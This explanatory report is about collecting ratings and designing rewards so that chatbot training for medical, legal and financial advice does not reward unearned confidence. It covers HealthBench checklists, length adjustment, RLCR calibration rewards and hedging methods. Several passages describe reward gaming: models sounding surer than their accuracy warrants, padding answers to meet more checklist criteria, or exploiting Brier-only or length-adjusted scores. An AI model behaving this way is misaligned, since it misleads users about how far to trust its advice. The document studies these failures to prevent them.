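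## Collecting and using ratings without rewarding unearned confidence

Whether training rewards a confident tone depends heavily on how often raters notice mistakes, so developers who want to train on ratings should choose their raters first.

### Choose raters who can catch mistakes

Experts catch the most mistakes but cost the most. A developer can use less expert time by having an expert mark each answer once for accuracy, then having lay raters compare the answers for clarity and tone. Four answers to a question make six pairs, so the expert reads four answers instead of the twelve they would read when comparing every pair.

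Lay raters who have to judge accuracy need sources and time. Putting the relevant page of a medical guideline or statute next to the answers would probably help more than telling raters to look things up. Hosking and colleagues' raters had that instruction and still missed most of the errors in assertive answers. Extra time alone may not help much, since Wen and colleagues' participants used all the time they had on the passage questions and still accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers.

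A developer could measure how often raters notice errors by including some answers with known errors. A rater who catches 6 of 20 has an estimated detection rate of 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%, so the developer should pool results from many raters. If half of the planted answers sound confident and half sound hesitant, the developer can also check whether raters miss more errors in the confident ones. Including 20 planted answers in a set of 200 uses only a tenth of the ratings.

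### Score accuracy, completeness and tone separately

A single overall score lets a pleasant tone make up for a mistake. Asking about accuracy separately seems to help, since people who had to say which of two answers was correct weren't swayed by hedges. But one judgement can still affect another. Hosking and colleagues' raters, for example, reported extra factual errors in answers that were merely off topic. Having different people score each quality is safer, although it roughly triples the number of ratings.

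Averaging the three scores would bring the problem back, because a wrong answer could win on completeness and tone. Suppose answer A, which wrongly recommends antibiotics for green mucus, gets 1 out of 5 for accuracy and 5 for both completeness and tone, an average of 3.7. Answer B, which is right but brief, gets 5 for accuracy, 3 for completeness and 2 for tone, an average of 3.3. Under a better rule, an answer with a serious error always loses to one without, and completeness and tone decide only between answers of similar accuracy.

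Experts should count an omission as an error if the missing information would change what the person does, as an exception to a legal rule often would.

### Control length and decide what to say about authorship

The developer can ask for answers of similar length, but a strict limit may leave no room for a warning or an exception. Recording the length of each answer takes almost no effort and lets the developer adjust for length later, as Arena's style control does.

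Whether to tell raters who wrote an answer depends on how the ratings will be used. If they will train a chatbot, raters should know that an AI wrote both answers, because users will know this too. Researchers comparing AI answers with those of professionals should hide the source from most raters and show the rest random labels to measure the effect of disclosure. Detecting a label effect of 0.3 standard deviations, about the size that Reis and colleagues found, takes roughly 175 people per label.

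### Include questions that nobody can answer yet

People often leave out important facts when they ask for advice, so some of the rated questions should leave them out too. For example, "How much paracetamol can I give my daughter?" has no single safe answer without her age or weight. A rater who wants a number may mark down an answer that asks for this information, so the instructions should say which fact is missing and that a good answer will ask for it or explain how the dose depends on it.

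A model trained only on such questions might learn to ask for more information every time, which would be unhelpful. Each question therefore needs a second version that supplies the missing fact. The right response is to ask for the daughter's age when it is missing and give the dose when it is included, so a model that always hedges fails the second version. The main drawback is that someone with professional knowledge has to write both versions.

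Asking for missing facts doesn't have to lower an answer's score. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (Heo, Han et al., 2026) describes a prompt that tells a model to check the question for mistaken premises, identify missing information, ask focused questions when needed, and give useful guidance under stated assumptions. All four models tested with the prompt scored higher on HealthBench Professional, which grades answers against doctors' criteria, even after scores were adjusted for length.

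### Grading against doctors' criteria

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, replaces raters' overall preferences with a checklist for each conversation. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a similar Chinese test, reports that 262 doctors wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. The criteria cover qualities including accuracy, completeness, communication and awareness of context (HTN, *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*, 2025). An AI model, GPT-4.1, checks whether an answer meets each criterion.

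Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, as *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains. Negative points are for things an answer shouldn't do. The score for a conversation is the total divided by the highest possible total. Here is an invented checklist for the question about green mucus:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
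| Explains that green mucus is common in viral colds | +8 | No | Yes |
| Says that antibiotics don't work on viruses | +5 | No | No |
| Says when to see a doctor | +5 | No | Yes |
| Urges antibiotics without an examination | −9 | Yes | No |
| Score | 18 possible | −50% | 72% |

The score doesn't reward Answer A for its length and warmth or penalize Answer B for saying "probably". Uncertainty affects the score only where a doctor has written a criterion about it. For example, a doctor could give 4 points for saying that only an examination can settle the matter, or take away 6 for presenting a guess as a diagnosis. Such criteria can reward doubt where it is warranted, but the score doesn't measure calibration because it doesn't otherwise depend on how sure an answer sounds.

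The AI grader could still penalize hedging, as some smaller AI judges do. Developers should check for this by adding hedges to some answers that meet a criterion and seeing whether the grader's verdicts change.

Experts also disagree about what belongs on the list. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because doctors chose the criteria and their weights by hand, without a stated rationale, so different questions may have different standards. GAPS generates its criteria automatically from clinical guidelines. That makes grading more consistent where a guideline exists, but many legal and financial questions have no equivalent guideline. Several experts could also set the points independently. Where they disagree, the criterion could reward an answer for explaining that professionals disagree.

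### How checklists reward long answers

A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, which may have helped AI models when OpenAI compared them with doctors. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored doctors' answers in April 2025, and that OpenAI acknowledged doctors don't usually write chat-style replies.

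HealthBench Professional, a later version, covers consultations, documentation and medical research, according to Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. It also introduced an adjustment for length:

adjusted score = score − c × (characters − 2,000)

Heo and colleagues set c, the penalty per extra character, at 0.0000294 for HealthBench Professional and 0.0000784 for HealthBench Hard, a more difficult set of questions. An extra 1,000 characters lowers the score by about 3 points out of 100 on Professional and 8 on Hard. They used the formula to compare their medical model, KMed-31B, with two general models, and GPT-5 mini graded the answers.

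| Model | Hard | Hard, adjusted | Professional | Professional, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMed-31B | 41.9 | 25.3 | 50.2 | 43.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.6 | 41.2 | 62.4 | 59.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.3 | 32.0 | 67.9 | 57.8 |

KMed-31B falls from first to last of the three on Hard because its answers averaged about 4,100 characters, compared with 1,700 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Heo and colleagues also used a checklist as the reward in training. They trained one version of a model with a judge that scored each criterion separately, and another with a judge that read the whole checklist and gave one overall score.

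| Judge's method | Hard | Hard, adjusted | Professional | Professional, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One criterion at a time | 56.2 | 3.8 | 68.3 | 44.6 |
| One overall score | 50.5 | 31.9 | 64.1 | 53.5 |

Scoring each criterion separately produced answers about twice as long as giving one overall score. Heo and colleagues suggest that separate scoring keeps rewarding each extra criterion an answer meets, whereas an overall score stops rising once the answer is good enough. So a model can learn to write exhaustive answers even if no rater preferred a long one.

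But the adjustment is crude. A blank answer that met no criteria would score 15.7 on Hard, because it is 2,000 characters under the limit. That is four times the adjusted score of the model trained one criterion at a time, whose answers presumably contained plenty of good advice. A developer who used the adjusted score as a reward would need to remove the bonus for short answers, or the model might learn to say very little.

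### Rewarding calibration

Checklists improve the measure of quality, but a model can also earn its reward partly for knowing how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, developed such a method at MIT and called it reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, and receives

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

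where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared part is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A model earns the most reward when its stated confidence matches its chance of being right, so hedging too much also loses reward. If the chance of being right is p and the stated confidence is q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². The subtracted part is zero only when q equals p. The remaining p² grows with p, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

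The reward needs both the correctness part and the Brier score. With the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Some other measures of calibration fail even when combined with the correctness part. The logarithmic score, for instance, puts no limit on the penalty for confident mistakes. A model that was right 60% of the time and stated 60% confidence would average 0.60 for correctness minus a penalty of 0.67, or −0.07. It would do better to give a certainly wrong answer with 0% confidence, which would score 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the Brier version avoids this problem.

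They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The table shows accuracy and the average gap between confidence and accuracy on HotpotQA and on six question sets not used in training.

| Training | HotpotQA: right | Gap | New questions: right | Gap |
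|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

RLCR nearly eliminated the gap between confidence and accuracy on HotpotQA, with almost no loss of accuracy. The model trained only on correctness had accuracies of 63.0% and 53.9%, which are 37 and 46 points short of 100%, so its gaps are what one would expect if it claimed about 100% confidence every time. Its confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

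In MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, one of the researchers says that ordinary reinforcement learning "actively hurts" calibration. That is true on new questions, where the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 40 to 46 points, but on HotpotQA the gap shrank because accuracy rose. The article's claim that RLCR reduces calibration error by up to 90% also fits HotpotQA best. On new questions, RLCR's gap was 21 points, about half that of ordinary training but still large for someone deciding whether to trust a legal answer.

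RLCR's responses were also longer, averaging 249 tokens compared with 92, because the model wrote out its reasons for doubt. Without this step, the average fell to 113 tokens and the gap on HotpotQA rose to 9 points.

RLCR is hard to use for professional advice mainly because someone has to know the right answer. A developer can partly solve this by separating claims that can be checked, such as "You have 28 days to appeal", from judgements, such as "You should appeal". For judgements, the developer could replace correctness in the reward with the share of experts who accept the answer. If six in ten accept it, the model gets the highest reward by stating 60% confidence. The model would then learn to predict expert opinion, which is less useful than predicting the truth but probably better than claiming certainty. Damani and colleagues tested RLCR only on questions with checkable answers.

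### Putting the right amount of doubt into words

Most chatbot answers express doubt in words, so a model also needs to turn its confidence into suitable hedges. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, June 2026) describes a two-stage method. The model first learns to attach a confidence score to each sentence. A second language model then rewrites the answer, using hedges that people had rated as conveying about that much confidence.

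The first stage targets the model's internal confidence, or how consistently it gives the same answer. Before training, for example, a Llama model gave Zara as the birthplace of the architect Joseph Urban, with a stated confidence of 98%. When the question was repeated, its answers included Vienna (the right answer), Budapest and Ljubljana, so the researchers put its internal confidence at 15%.

During training, the model also predicts how many of its scores match its internal confidence. Answers with better-than-average scores get extra weight if that prediction is accurate. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match between stated and internal confidence, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.60 to 0.84. With the scores converted to words, it reached 0.82. Trained without the extra weight, it reached 0.77. GPT-5 scored 0.61, even with a prompt designed to help.

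This can make a model honest about its doubts without making it calibrated, since a mistake that it repeats consistently will still sound sure.

In the study's preference test, three graduate students who work with language models compared the method's answers with those of an earlier hedging method on 120 items. They preferred the new answers 98% of the time for variety and naturalness, 96% for suiting the context and 95% for helpfulness. But both methods hedge, and the earlier one tended to repeat the same phrases. The instructions also described users who wanted to know how sure the assistant was, and told raters to ignore whether the answers were correct. The test therefore shows that these raters preferred varied, natural hedges to repetitive ones, but not whether people would choose an answer with well-placed hedges over a plain, confident one.

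The impersonal hedges Kim and colleagues tested didn't clearly put people off the AI, which offers some hope, but the researchers placed them at random. A better test would expand Liu and colleagues' comparison to include a plain version of every answer, use lay raters, and report results separately for right and wrong answers.

Varied wording also has a drawback, because readers disagree about what a hedge means. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore represents each phrase by a range of probabilities instead of a single number. If answers that sound 90% sure are right only 60% of the time, the method also rewrites them with phrases that convey about 60%. It improved calibration by up to 58% on the kinds of questions it was fitted to. However, AI models estimated how sure each phrase sounds, so a developer should check those estimates with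 people before using the method on medical answers.

### A test to run after training

The developer should keep a set of questions out of training and put them to the model before and after. Experts mark the answers right or wrong. A separate group, who don't know the marks, say how likely each answer sounds to be right, from 0% to 100%. Lay raters then choose between the old and new answers to each question. Here are invented results for three trained copies:

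| | Before training | Confident copy | Calibrated copy | Always-hedging copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70% | 71% | 77% | 70% |
| How sure the answers sound | 75% | 90% | 79% | 70% |
| Overconfidence | 5 points | 19 points | 2 points | 0 points |
| A right answer sounds surer than a wrong one | 65% | 54% | 72% | 50% |
| Wins against the old answers | | 64% | 57% | 38% |

People prefer the confident copy, which sounds much surer but is hardly more accurate. A developer who looked only at the win rate would release it instead of the calibrated copy. The always-hedging copy is not overconfident overall, but its tone doesn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, because both sound equally sure.

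The developer should also look at how raters compared the two models' answers to questions that the old model got right and the new one got wrong. The new model should lose nearly all of these comparisons. If it wins half, raters aren't noticing the mistakes, and a higher win rate on other questions is little evidence of better quality.

Detecting small differences in accuracy takes many questions. With 400 questions, chance can move a measured accuracy of 70% by about 4.5 points in either direction, so the confident copy's one-point gain could easily be chance, while its 15-point rise in how sure it sounds would be hard to explain that way. Health, law and money each need their own set of questions, since in a combined set good calibration on medicines could hide overconfidence about tax. If confidence rises without a matching rise in accuracy in any of the three, the developer can go back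 to an earlier copy, correct the reward model's penalty for hedging, or train again with a larger β to keep the model closer to where it started.
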